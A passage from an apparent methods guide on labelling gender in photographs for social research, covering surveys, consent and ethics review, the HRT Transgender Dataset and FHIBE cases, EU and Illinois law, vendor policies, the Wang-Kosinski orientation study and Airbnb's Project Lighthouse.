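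Asking people is the only one of these methods that measures identity. A researcher who can contact the people in the photographs, such as a university's staff or panel survey members, can draw a random subsample and ask them to describe their gender. The question should allow more than one answer, because in the conference survey that Strauss and colleagues cite, two-thirds of those who chose "nonbinary" also chose another option. Rasmussen and colleagues accept a single non-binary category for publication, since a rarer term could identify one person in a small profession.

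A subsample must be large to give precise estimates for non-binary people. If their true share is 1%, 1,000 replies will include about ten of them. If half of those ten smile in their portraits, the margin of error on that figure is 31 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would require about 385 non-binary people, and therefore about 38,500 replies. Design-based supervised learning helps little here, because a label of "woman" or "man" carries hardly any information about who is non-binary.

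Uneven response rates can distort an estimate more than a small sample does. If 60% of non-binary people reply to a survey about gender and only 30% of everyone else does, a true share of 1% will appear as about 2%. Researchers could reduce this risk by putting the question in a general survey that people have other reasons to answer.

When researchers cannot contact the people they study, public statements can partly substitute for asking them. Keyes suggests looking at the pronouns and terms in people's own social media profiles, such as "enby", an informal word for a non-binary person. This respects what people say about themselves, but it finds only those who choose to say it in public, so the count is at best a minimum.

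## Obtaining photographs and respecting the people in them

Asking people about their gender also gives them a chance to refuse. Studies that use photographs from newspapers, websites or social media rarely offer that chance, and US research rules seldom require it.

### Why public photographs escape ethics review

At US universities, ethics committees called institutional review boards check research on people. They apply the Common Rule, the regulations that most federal agencies impose on research they fund or conduct. A study of existing photographs can avoid full review under this rule in two ways.

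A review board can decide that a study of newspaper photographs has no human subjects. The University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule* explains that the rule protects living individuals if the researcher interacts with them or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. A photograph on a front page may identify someone, but it is hardly private.

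If the board considers the information private, the research may still be exempt. The rule exempts some "secondary research", which HHS, the US health department, describes as reusing information that someone collected for another purpose. Researchers don't need consent if the information is publicly available. The Social Security Administration's version of the rule also exempts secondary research if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people, and don't contact or re-identify them. A spreadsheet with entries such as "woman, page 3" could meet the recording condition, but a folder of faces probably could not.

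The rules make it easier to guess people's gender than to ask them. If a team wants to check its labels by asking some of the people pictured to describe their gender, it has to go back to the review board, because asking counts as interaction.

Weak oversight also makes mistakes hard to discover. In *Autobiography of an Audit*, Keyes, Austin and Zimmer (2020) argue that outsiders can rarely scrutinise research that builds databases from online content, because review boards have a limited role and researchers are guarded about how they collect and share data.

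### What people have agreed to

When a woman poses for her local newspaper after a charity run, she agrees to let the paper print her picture, but not to take part in research or to have software classify her gender from her appearance. She might accept a study of how newspapers cover sport but object to the gender label, especially if strangers often misgender her.

A Creative Commons licence, which allows others to reuse a work, comes from the copyright owner, who is often the photographer rather than the person pictured. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many developers wrongly assume such a licence settles privacy concerns. They also give the example of Dollar Street, a collection of photographs that documents how it obtained its subjects' consent, but AI development was not among the stated purposes.

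Critics of scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites, argue that people share pictures for a particular audience and purpose, and that moving a picture elsewhere can wrong them even if the original was public. Privacy scholars call this idea contextual integrity. It explains why someone might post a holiday photograph publicly and still object to finding it in a research database.

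The argument for requiring consent is weaker when the photographs are themselves a matter of public interest. If researchers needed consent from everyone in a newspaper's pictures, they could not study the newspaper's choices. People who refused might also differ from those who agreed, which would bias the count. A study that counts women on front pages examines the editors' choices more than the people pictured. This defence does not cover a study that collects photographs because the people in them are transgender, since it singles those people out.

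### The HRT Transgender Dataset

Karl Ricanek's laboratory at the University of North Carolina Wilmington built the HRT (hormone replacement therapy) Transgender Dataset from YouTube videos of 38 transgender people. The videos showed how each person had changed over a year or more of treatment, and people often made them to help other transgender people, who had few sources of information. The lab extracted more than a million frames. It wanted face recognition software to keep recognising people after hormones had changed their faces, and Ricanek publicly suggested that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border undetected.

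In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin (2022) investigated the dataset using archived web pages and about 90 emails that the university released under a public records law. Their findings contradicted most of what the lab had told journalists and people in the videos.

| The lab's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences | All the videos they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which prohibited reuse elsewhere |
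| The lab had contacted the people who made them | There was no record of this, and some people had complained that nobody told them |
| The lab shared only links to the videos | An online folder contained the complete video files |
| The lab stopped sharing in 2014 | Researchers were still gaining access in 2017 |

The university had lost most of its emails from before 2014, so the missing records don't prove that the lab contacted nobody. But in 2015 a member of the team told an outside researcher that the lab had compiled the videos without written consent. Ricanek had said that he tried to notify people as a courtesy and included them whether or not he could reach them, so even by his account he did not require their agreement. He did not answer the auditors' questions.

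The lab received 16 requests for the data from 15 institutions in seven countries and approved them all. The applicants included psychologists and marketing researchers as well as computer scientists. One recipient later became a professor elsewhere and gave the data to his students. The few recipients who replied to Keyes and Austin said that the lab had never asked them to destroy their copies. In April 2021 the folder of videos was still online, without a password.

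Videos removed from YouTube remained part of the research. By February 2015, 13 videos had gone offline, and a team member pointed out that the lab could not share images from them without permission. Ricanek approved the release anyway. Some recipients also printed faces from the dataset in their papers, where people who had changed their minds were unlikely to be able to remove them.

The university had not considered the project eligible for ethics review. Yet Keyes and Austin reconstructed 29 of the videos and their makers' profiles from links that were almost ten years old. For 17, they also found names, email addresses or other social media accounts. The project would have needed review under the university's rules as of 2021, which required researchers to apply if their data could identify someone, even if the data were already public.

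To tell people that they were in the dataset, Keyes and Austin had to identify them, which those people had not agreed to either. They decided that not telling them would be worse and emailed seven of them, none of whom replied.

With only 38 people to contact, the lab could have asked each of them before downloading anything.

### Protecting people without asking them

Scheuerman and colleagues also used public pictures of transgender people when they tested classifiers on Instagram photographs, but they handled the pictures differently. They stored no usernames, destroyed the files after the analysis and never published the dataset. They illustrated the paper with stock photographs.

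These precautions address most of what went wrong in Wilmington. Deleting the dataset means nobody can request it later, and leaving photographs out of the paper prevents readers from recognising the people in them. Leaving out usernames offers limited protection, because a face can identify its owner and a reverse image search may lead to the original post while it is still online.

The precautions also have drawbacks. Other researchers can't rerun the classifiers on the same pictures or check the hashtags against them, so they can't investigate the unusually small sample behind Microsoft's result for #woman. A team could keep the classifiers' scores without the faces so that others can at least check the arithmetic. Without usernames, a team also can't find and remove the picture of someone who later objects.

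Secure storage and prompt deletion limit the harm that can follow collection, but they do not replace consent. The people pictured had no say in whether software would label them. The best argument for going ahead without asking them is that the study tested whether commercial services misgender people like them and published results for groups rather than individuals. Many of them might have welcomed the study, but the researchers could not know which ones.

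Messaging 2,450 strangers to ask for their consent to a study of transgender and non-binary faces would probably have alarmed some of them, and those who agreed might have looked different from those who ignored the message. Researchers in this position could ask a smaller group, or discuss the plan with people from the community before collecting anything. Community advisers can improve a study, but they can't consent for everyone else.

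### What people accept

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of which labels people find acceptable. It surveyed 3,745 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about software that judged people from portraits. Half were told that an advertising company used the software to choose product advertisements for social media users, and the rest that an employer used it to help assess job applicants.

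Workers rated eight kinds of inference from 1 (strongly agree that it is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as the neutral point. The researchers varied the wording, replacing "acceptable" with "fair" or "reasonable", for example, but this had little effect on the answers. Engelmann and colleagues' *Appendix* (2022) gives the average ratings:

| Inference from a face | Advertising | Hiring |
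|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotional expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Intelligence | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.29 | 5.18 |

According to the paper's summary, people agreed with inferring gender for advertising but not for hiring. But the average for hiring was 3.82, which is close to neutral, so workers are better described as divided than opposed. The contrast between gender and traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness is much clearer, since workers rejected inferring those two traits in both settings.

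When workers explained their ratings, more than half of those who accepted gender inference wrote that software can tell someone's gender from a face. Among those who rejected it for hiring, 44% considered gender irrelevant to the decision, 24% expected harm such as discrimination, and 17% thought software could not tell someone's gender. Among those who rejected it for advertising, the most common objection was that software could not tell (33%), and 12% considered gender irrelevant.

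These answers partly support research that publishes only totals. Gender is relevant to a study of whether newspapers show fewer women, and no individual gains or loses a job because of the label. But Engelmann and colleagues did not ask about research, or about software that labels people without their knowledge. A worker who accepts gender-based advertising might still object to having their photograph collected.

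The sample also provides little evidence about the people with the most to lose. Only 0.4% of the workers, about 15 people, gave their gender as something other than male or female, and the published figures don't show how transgender workers answered. Mechanical Turk workers may also be unusually relaxed about labelling faces, because some of them do it for a living.

More recent surveys about software that reads emotions, rather than gender, suggest that averages can hide such differences. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Gender and the Machine* describes research by Andalibi and Ingber (2025), who found that transgender, non-binary and disabled people were less comfortable than others with the use of this software at work. People of colour had more positive attitudes than white people, so belonging to a minority does not by itself predict opposition.

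### A collection built on consent

Sony AI tried to show that developers can test image software without scraping photographs. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Xiang and colleagues obtained the pictures through data companies, which recruited people to submit photographs of themselves.

Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe how consent worked:

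- Before signing up, people learned what the project was for, how much it paid and that Sony would publish their pictures. The invitation also warned of risks such as deepfakes.
- Everyone had to be an adult and pass a short English test, because the consent form was in English.
- If two people appeared in a photograph, both had to sign. Software painted over bystanders, and a person checked the result.
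- Anyone can withdraw at any time and keep the payment. Sony aims to act on requests within 30 days, replaces the picture where possible and tells everyone who downloaded the collection to delete the old version.

Participants accepted in advance that withdrawal has limits. Sony can't recall published papers or software that has already been tested, and it has to rely on other users to delete their copies. It keeps a record of who downloaded the collection, so it can at least contact them.

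Participants earned at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that minimum. High pay can make a poor person less free to refuse. It also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the submitter was not the person pictured. They then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online. A match doesn't prove fraud, since people may submit pictures they have already posted. But if matches are as common among the people they didn't search for, the consent of more than 50 others in the published collection is open to doubt.

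Participants reported their own attributes, including age, ancestry and pronouns. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly. Participants could also decline to answer. Staff who checked the data could question a hair colour but were not allowed to correct anyone's pronouns. One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the self-reported attributes, but its detailed table lists only pronouns.

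When Xiang and colleagues gave CLIP the option of a gender-neutral description, it selected that option with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". Some non-binary people use "she" or "he", so pronouns don't establish a person's gender identity, but they were enough to reveal this difference. CLIP also often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

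A social scientist may not be able to repeat that test because FHIBE's terms forbid users to infer gender from the photographs or to evaluate tools that sort people into categories by their bodily features. These restrictions apply even though participants agreed to the publication of their pictures and to research on bias.

### The price of asking

Sony paid about $308,500 for the 28,703 photographs it collected for FHIBE, and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It published only 36% of the photographs. A fifth of those it bought had problems with the consent or copyright forms. Altogether the project cost about $74 per published photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Guilbeault and Desikan found 1.2 million faces online. Buying that many photographs at the $10.75 Sony paid for each one it collected would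 cost $12.9 million.

A smaller project could cost much less. Sony spent much of its money on worldwide recruitment and detailed annotation, such as outlines of each person's clothing, which a study of gender does not need. The Chicago Face Database, an older collection whose participants also gave consent, paid them $20 each. At that rate, a researcher could pay 385 women and 385 men a total of $15,400 to each provide a photograph and describe their gender. That would be enough people to estimate a recall of 90% to within 3 percentage points for each group.

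The result might not apply to other photographs, however. People in FHIBE usually stand near the camera and in the centre of the picture, and many of the models that Xiang and colleagues tested did better on FHIBE than on scraped collections. A classifier would probably have higher recall on FHIBE than on news photographs, where people turn away or stand in crowds.

Participants are also a selected group. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and only 4% from Europe. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including Illinois and Texas, probably because of privacy laws. People who dislike software analysing their faces presumably stayed away too. These absences matter more when researchers estimate how common a group is than when they test whether software works.

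To answer questions about the media, researchers have to study the pictures that the media published, whatever their budget. New portraits of consenting volunteers can't show whom editors chose to print on last year's front pages, though researchers can use volunteers' photographs to test their instruments.

### Sending photographs to a company

A researcher who uses a commercial classifier or vision-language model usually uploads each photograph to the company's servers. Depending on the contract, the company may store the picture, let staff inspect it or use it to improve its products. If the company keeps a copy, that copy will remain after the researcher destroys their own files. Scheuerman and colleagues faced this risk when they tested commercial services, and they discuss how to limit the misuse of people's data in such tests.

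Even a project designed around consent may depend on outside services. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues used Google Cloud Vision to look for company logos and check whether submitted photographs were already online. This added little exposure, because participants had agreed to have their pictures published and transferred abroad. People whose pictures come from a private archive or a closed social media group have not given similar consent.

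Before uploading photographs to a company's AI model, researchers should find out how long the company keeps images, whether it trains models on them and whether it offers a contract that prohibits both. Terms for business customers often differ from those for a free chatbot, so a research assistant who uploads photographs through a personal account may lose the protections the team arranged. The team should also save a dated copy of the terms, because companies change them.

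Researchers can also reduce what they send. Cropping each picture to one person removes bystanders, and deleting the hidden data that cameras attach to a file can remove the place and time of the photograph. File names need checking too, because a name such as "transwoman_012.jpg" would reveal to the company something far more sensitive than the gender label the researcher requested.

Hiring online coders also means showing the photographs to strangers, who can save copies. For sensitive pictures, it is safer to use a few trained coders who have signed a confidentiality agreement, along with an open model that runs on the team's own computers. A local model may be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate, because the team can measure the extra errors with a validation sample but can't reliably retrieve a photograph that has left its control.

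## Following the rules on inferring sensitive attributes

Data protection law applies to photographs even if they never leave the team's computers, and to the gender labels that software attaches to them. As of late 2026, EU law is more lenient about gender than about most other attributes software might infer from a face.

| Attribute inferred from a face | Special protection under the GDPR | Status under the EU AI Act |
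|---|---|---|
| Gender or age | No | Neither banned nor high-risk as a category |
| Race | Yes | Banned, with exceptions |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Banned, with exceptions |
| Ethnic origin or health | Yes | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |

### Photographs under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. A photograph of a recognisable living person is therefore personal data, even if a newspaper has printed it. Nineteenth-century portraits fall outside the regulation because their subjects are dead.

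The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not one of these categories, and biometric data counts only when it is used to identify a particular person.

Eurosmart's *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"* sets out three tests for biometric data. The data must describe physical or behavioural characteristics, result from specific technical processing, and serve to identify someone uniquely. Sorting people into categories fails the third test. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the example of a shop that chooses advertisements by customers' apparent gender and age. The shop is not processing biometric data if its cameras only classify people and create no templates that could identify them. The same reasoning should cover software that labels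 faces by gender in news photographs.

The stricter rules apply if the team also matches faces, because it is then recognising individuals. For example, researchers who want to count each politician only once might save the list of numbers that a neural network produced for each face and look for near-identical lists. A team that needs only gender labels should delete these lists once it has the labels.

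Gender labels can also reveal more sensitive information when combined with other data. If software labels both people in an engagement photograph "woman", and the researchers record them as a couple, the data reveals their apparent sexual orientation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a Court of Justice ruling that data that can reveal such information belongs to the special categories. The HRT Transgender Dataset would raise a similar problem because its videos showed that people were receiving hormone treatment, which is health information.

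Even ordinary personal data needs a legal basis. Public universities often rely on their public task, and other organisations on a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. The GDPR generally lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer. They don't have to notify everyone in a large photograph collection if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a description of the study. They must also collect only the data they need and remove identifying details where possible.

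In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, published draft guidelines that try to clarify these allowances. According to Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research* (2026), the draft covers what counts as scientific research, which legal bases are common and when reuse of data is presumed compatible with the original purpose. But the draft does not deal specifically with biometric data, as Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) notes, so it offers little help with stored face measurements.

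The duty to collect no more data than necessary also applies to gender. Agence Europe's *A customer's gender identity is not necessary* reports a January 2025 ruling that people do not have to disclose their gender identity to buy a train ticket. In research, gender labels are necessary for a study of the share of women in news photographs, but not for a study of how many people wear ties in company portraits.

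### The Deldits ruling on accurate gender data

Personal data must also be accurate, and the Court of Justice applied this requirement to gender in the Deldits case. According to *GDPR and transgender identity* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), an Iranian national obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that the person was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum register recorded the refugee as female.

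The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2025 that an authority must correct gender data shown to be inaccurate. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on right of rectification of gender identity*, the authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not proof of surgery.

The ruling concerned a state register, and the Court has not said how it applies to labels in a research dataset. Accuracy depends partly on what the data is for, so a column's name matters. If a column headed "gender" lists a woman as a man, she has a strong case for having it corrected. If the column is headed "gender perceived by three coders", the same entry may be an accurate record of what the coders thought. EU countries can restrict the right to correction in research, so her rights also depend on where the researchers work.

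Official records can still contain either sex or gender. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, criticises a later Hungarian ruling for being in tension with Deldits and rejects the idea that only the birth registry may supply data on sex. It suggests keeping sex at birth in the birth registry and current sex or gender identity in identification databases. Researchers who take reference labels from official records need to know which of these the records contain.

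### What the AI Act bans

The EU AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that data does not have to identify anyone to count as biometric under the Act. The data a gender classifier processes can therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

A "biometric categorisation system" is software that assigns people to categories using their biometric data. The definition excludes software that categorises people only by their clothes or accessories, such as a program that detects ties. Most gender classifiers probably fall within the definition, because they use the face and researchers can't show that these classifiers rely on clothing alone.

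The Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or gender identity.

A classifier can still meet the AI Act's definition of biometric categorisation when researchers publish only totals. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list software that counts demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity as an example of categorising individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum instead reads the passage as describing group analysis that falls outside the ban. The disagreement doesn't matter for gender, which the ban omits, but it could matter for race.

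The Act also imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that infer characteristics in the GDPR's special categories. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, cameras that infer travellers' age and gender at a border are not high-risk on this ground, but they could be on another if officials used the results to assess the risk a traveller posed. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

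The rules on race are a problem for researchers who want to measure a classifier's errors on Black women, for example. They have three main options:

- **Human coders** can label race without any AI system categorising people. The GDPR still protects the labels as special-category data, so the team needs one of its exceptions, such as the one for research under national law.
- **Skin colour** can replace race. The Commission says that categorising people by skin colour is different from inferring their race. But the GDPR may still apply in full if the labels reveal racial origin.
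- **The dataset exception** allows software to label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including images. The Commission explains that such labels may be necessary to prevent discrimination.

The wording of the dataset exception seems broad enough for a study of race in newspaper photographs, but the Commission's examples concern biased algorithms, medical diagnosis and police work. A team that wants to rely on the exception should get legal advice and be able to show that it obtained the photographs lawfully.

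### The research exemption and the new dates

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A classifier that a university team trains for its own study could qualify. A commercial service or general-purpose vision-language model probably would not, because its developer built it for many other uses. A second exemption covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, but it would rarely apply to a study of newspapers. Exempt projects must still meet professional and ethical standards, according to AI Act Explorer.

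For gender labels, the exemption matters mainly because of the duty to inform people in Article 50. Since August 2026, that article has required organisations that use biometric categorisation systems to tell the people exposed to them. The duty covers gender classifiers even though they are neither banned nor high-risk as a category. A shop can put up a sign, but a researcher with ten years of news photographs can't reach everyone in them, and the Act does not specify who is "exposed" to software that analyses an old picture. A public web page about the study is a sensible precaution, although no regulator has confirmed that it would be enough.

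The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for high-risk uses such as inferring ethnic origin now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

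The amendment also lets more organisations use special-category data to find and correct bias in AI systems, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. A company could use this provision to check whether its hiring software rejects more Black women. The provision probably would not help a sociologist who measures bias in newspapers, because that bias comes from editors rather than an AI system.

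### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The state law that worries researchers most is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private organisations to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a biometric identifier, including a scan of "face geometry". People can sue over a violation without proving further harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover them for repeated scans.

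Photographs are not biometric identifiers under this law, but courts have allowed people to sue over measurements that software extracted from photographs. Whether researchers need consent to use a gender classifier depends largely on whether the law covers measurements that cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California ruled that the law did not cover numerical "face signatures" that could not identify anyone. Illinois state courts do not have to follow that ruling, but it gives researchers another reason to delete face measurements after labelling.

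The law exempts government agencies, so it does not apply to state universities. Several federal judges have also dismissed claims against private universities, ruling that their student lending makes them financial institutions, which are exempt too. Companies and independent research organisations can't count on either exemption.

Using facial data for a good purpose can still lead to a lawsuit. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of measurements from about a million Flickr photographs, to help developers reduce bias in facial analysis. Illinois residents sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the collection, including Microsoft. In 2022 a federal court ruled in Microsoft's favour because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. A researcher outside Illinois might have the same defence, but might need years in court to establish it.

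### What companies allow

Companies have imposed their own limits. In February 2020 Google's Cloud Vision service began labelling people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google told developers that software can't infer someone's gender from appearance. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw several face analysis features, including those that inferred gender and age, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

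Both decisions reduced the risk that those services would misgender people. They also made earlier research harder to check, because nobody can now rerun Schwemmer and colleagues' test of Google's gender labels on the same service. Researchers who still need such labels may turn to tools with less documentation.

Amazon kept gender labels in Rekognition but published guidance on their use. According to the guidance, the labels describe how a face looks in a particular image, and customers should not use them to determine anyone's gender identity. Amazon advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services, and recommends them for aggregate statistics. A study that reports the share of women in news photographs fits this advice well if it describes the result as perceived gender.

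The policies of companies that sell vision-language models are less specific about gender:

- OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying individuals by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. They don't say whether gender is one.
- Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race and religious belief.
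- Google's policy of December 2024 for generative AI prohibits using personal data or biometrics without consent where the law requires consent.

A researcher could reasonably read all three as permitting aggregate counts of perceived gender, but OpenAI could read its own policy more strictly. A team should check the version in force when it labels its pictures and ask for written permission if the wording is unclear. Running a model on the team's own computers avoids an online service's usage policy, though the model's licence may have its own restrictions.

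### Inferring sexual orientation from faces

A 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tested how well software could infer sexual orientation from photographs. They collected 35,326 face images from a dating website, about half of them from people looking for a partner of the same sex. They used a ready-made face recognition network to turn each face into about 4,000 numbers, then trained a simple classifier to predict orientation from those numbers.

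With one picture per person, the classifier had an AUC of 81% for men, compared with 61% for human judges. With five pictures, its AUC for men rose to 91%. Its results for women were lower. AUC is the measure that Meister and colleagues used, and an AUC of 81% does not mean that the classifier would label 81% of men in an ordinary crowd correctly.

Wang and Kosinski defended the study as a warning. They argued that companies and governments were already using software to detect intimate traits, and that their study used only widely available methods. In countries that punish homosexuality, even a weak classifier could be dangerous. Gay rights organisations replied that the study was flawed and could itself put people at risk.

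Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, accept that the classification results are interesting but criticise what the researchers concluded from them. They start with the problem that also makes "non-binary" labels unreliable, which is that the group is rare. Suppose 4% of people are gay, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. The share of people labelled gay who really are gay is

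$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.90}{0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.10} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three-quarters of the people the classifier labels gay are straight. Even if it labelled every gay person correctly, it would have to label about 96% of straight people correctly for half of its "gay" labels to be right.

Gelman and colleagues write that neither this study nor an earlier one with human judges suggests that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. Whether most would be depends on how many people the software flags. In Wang and Kosinski's simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, compared with nine of the top ten. Someone who wanted to target a few people could therefore be right much more often than the 27% suggests.

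A second criticism is that the sample came from a dating website, where people want potential partners to know their orientation and may choose their expression, grooming and photographs accordingly. Wang and Kosinski speculated that brighter faces among gay men might reflect differences in testosterone, but Gelman and colleagues suggest that gay men may edit their profile pictures more.

This criticism weakens the biological explanation more than the warning, because a hostile government would not care whether its software detected the effects of hormones on the face or the use of photo filters. But the people in greatest danger are those who hide their orientation, and the study tested people who had disclosed theirs. It therefore shows that software can detect signals of orientation in openly gay people's photographs, but not how well it would identify people who conceal theirs.

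Some of these objections also apply to gender labels:

| Objection | Does it apply to gender? |
|---|---|
| Most labels for a rare group are wrong | Not if women and men are about equally common, but yes for non-binary people and for collections with very few women |
| The sample is unlike the population | Yes, when researchers test a classifier on pictures unlike their own |
| Grooming and photography can look like biology | Yes, if the study claims to measure sex, but not if it measures perceived gender |
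| Two labels hide uncertainty | Yes, and an "unclear" label helps in both cases |
| The label may expose a secret | Rarely for most people, but it could reveal that someone is transgender |

If 90% of women and 90% of men are labeled correctly, 90% of "woman" labels are correct in a collection that is half women. If only 5% of the people are women, as in some sports photographs, only 32% of those labels are correct. The same arithmetic that counts against inferring sexual orientation can therefore also make individual gender labels unreliable when a collection is mostly one gender, although researchers can still correct the total number of women for these errors.

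Inferring gender from a photograph differs from inferring sexual orientation mainly in what people have chosen to disclose. Most people expect strangers to form an impression of their gender, and a study of perceived gender records that impression. Someone who tells only close friends that he is gay has not invited strangers to guess. A transgender person may also have told few people, so software that compares apparent gender with official records could cause similar harm by revealing that they are transgender.

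The AI Act would not necessarily prevent a similar study in Europe, because its ban does not apply to classifiers built solely for scientific research. The GDPR would still treat the inferred sexual orientation as special-category data.

### The campaign for a ban

In 2021 Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the LGBT+ group All Out and others in calling on the EU to ban software that infers gender or sexual orientation. More than 60 organisations supported the demand. Like Keyes, they argued that greater accuracy could not solve misgendering. They added that the software could deny people access to services or help hostile authorities target them.

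Some regulators and lawmakers supported the campaign. In June 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. The European Parliament included gender in the ban it proposed in 2023, but the final law left gender out.

The case for a ban is strongest when software uses the label to decide how to treat someone, for example whether to let them into a women's changing room. One mistake is enough to harm that person, and correcting the overall count for errors would not help them. A study that publishes only the share of women in the news does not treat anyone differently because of a label.

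A complete ban would also remove some evidence of discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru had to record the gender and skin type of the people in their test to show that commercial services were less accurate for darker-skinned women. People assigned those labels, so a ban only on labelling by software would still have allowed the test. It would have stopped researchers from labelling millions of pictures, because human labels cost too much at that scale, but they could still have labelled a random sample by hand.

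A narrower ban could prohibit decisions about individuals while allowing aggregate research. But if a research team keeps the labeled photographs after the study ends, someone else can use them to train software or look up individuals. An exception for research would therefore need technical safeguards as well as a promise to publish only totals.

### Project Lighthouse

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse uses such safeguards. Airbnb started it in 2020 with Color Of Change, a civil rights organisation, to find out whether hosts in the United States reject guests because of their perceived race. Hosts see a guest's name and often a photograph, so perceived race is the right thing to measure, even if it differs from how guests describe themselves.

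The project separates the information that someone would need to link a guest to a racial label:

1. Airbnb prepares the booking data and removes or generalises details that could single out a guest.
2. It sends photographs and first names to an outside partner, without the booking results.
3. People working for the partner record the race they perceive, and the partner returns the labels without the photographs or names.
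4. Airbnb combines the labels with the anonymised booking data and compares the groups.

The anonymisation relies on k-anonymity, which makes each person's row identical to those of at least $k-1$ others. With $k=5$, someone who knows a guest's details can narrow the search to no fewer than five rows. If all of those rows had the same racial label, that person would still learn the guest's label, so the project also requires a mixture of labels within each set of matching rows. Guests and hosts can opt out of the analysis.

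In results published in 2022, guests whom the coders perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. This is a gap of 2.7 percentage points, and it means that attempts by guests perceived as Black failed about 46% more often (8.6% compared with 5.9%). Airbnb would have found it difficult to measure this gap without some record of perceived race.

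A university could use the same design to study whether clients choose fewer women on a website that shows freelancers' portraits. Coders would see the portraits but not who was hired, and analysts would see the hiring results but not the portraits. Making rows alike removes detail, and changing labels to create a mixture adds errors that the analysis must allow for. The design also works badly for very small groups, because it may merge their members into broader categories.

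Project Lighthouse depends on the cooperation of Airbnb, which controls the data and decides what to publish. The project's opt-out also requires a way to contact the people in the photographs. Airbnb can notify its users, but a researcher with a newspaper archive can usually offer only a public notice and an address for objections.

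## Deciding whether to go ahead and what to report

A conference programme usually gives each speaker's name and employer, so a team studying speakers could contact them and ask their gender. The team needs a good reason to assign gender from portraits instead. A hypothetical study shows how a team might decide.

In 2020 an academic association promised to raise the share of women among its speakers by at least four percentage points. A small team wants to find out whether it kept that promise. The association's website has about 20,000 portraits, 2,000 for each year from 2016 to 2025, and the team has $500 for labelling.

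### Other ways to answer the question

The promise concerns women, not people who look like women, so the team would prefer to ask speakers their gender, but few may answer. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, emailed a survey to 139,882 social science authors, and 14% took part. If 18% of women and 12% of men replied, a group that is 30% women would appear to be 39% women. Many email addresses from 2016 will also have stopped working, so the bias could change over the decade and look like a trend. The team decides against surveying past speakers but advises the association to add an optional gender question to its form for future speakers.

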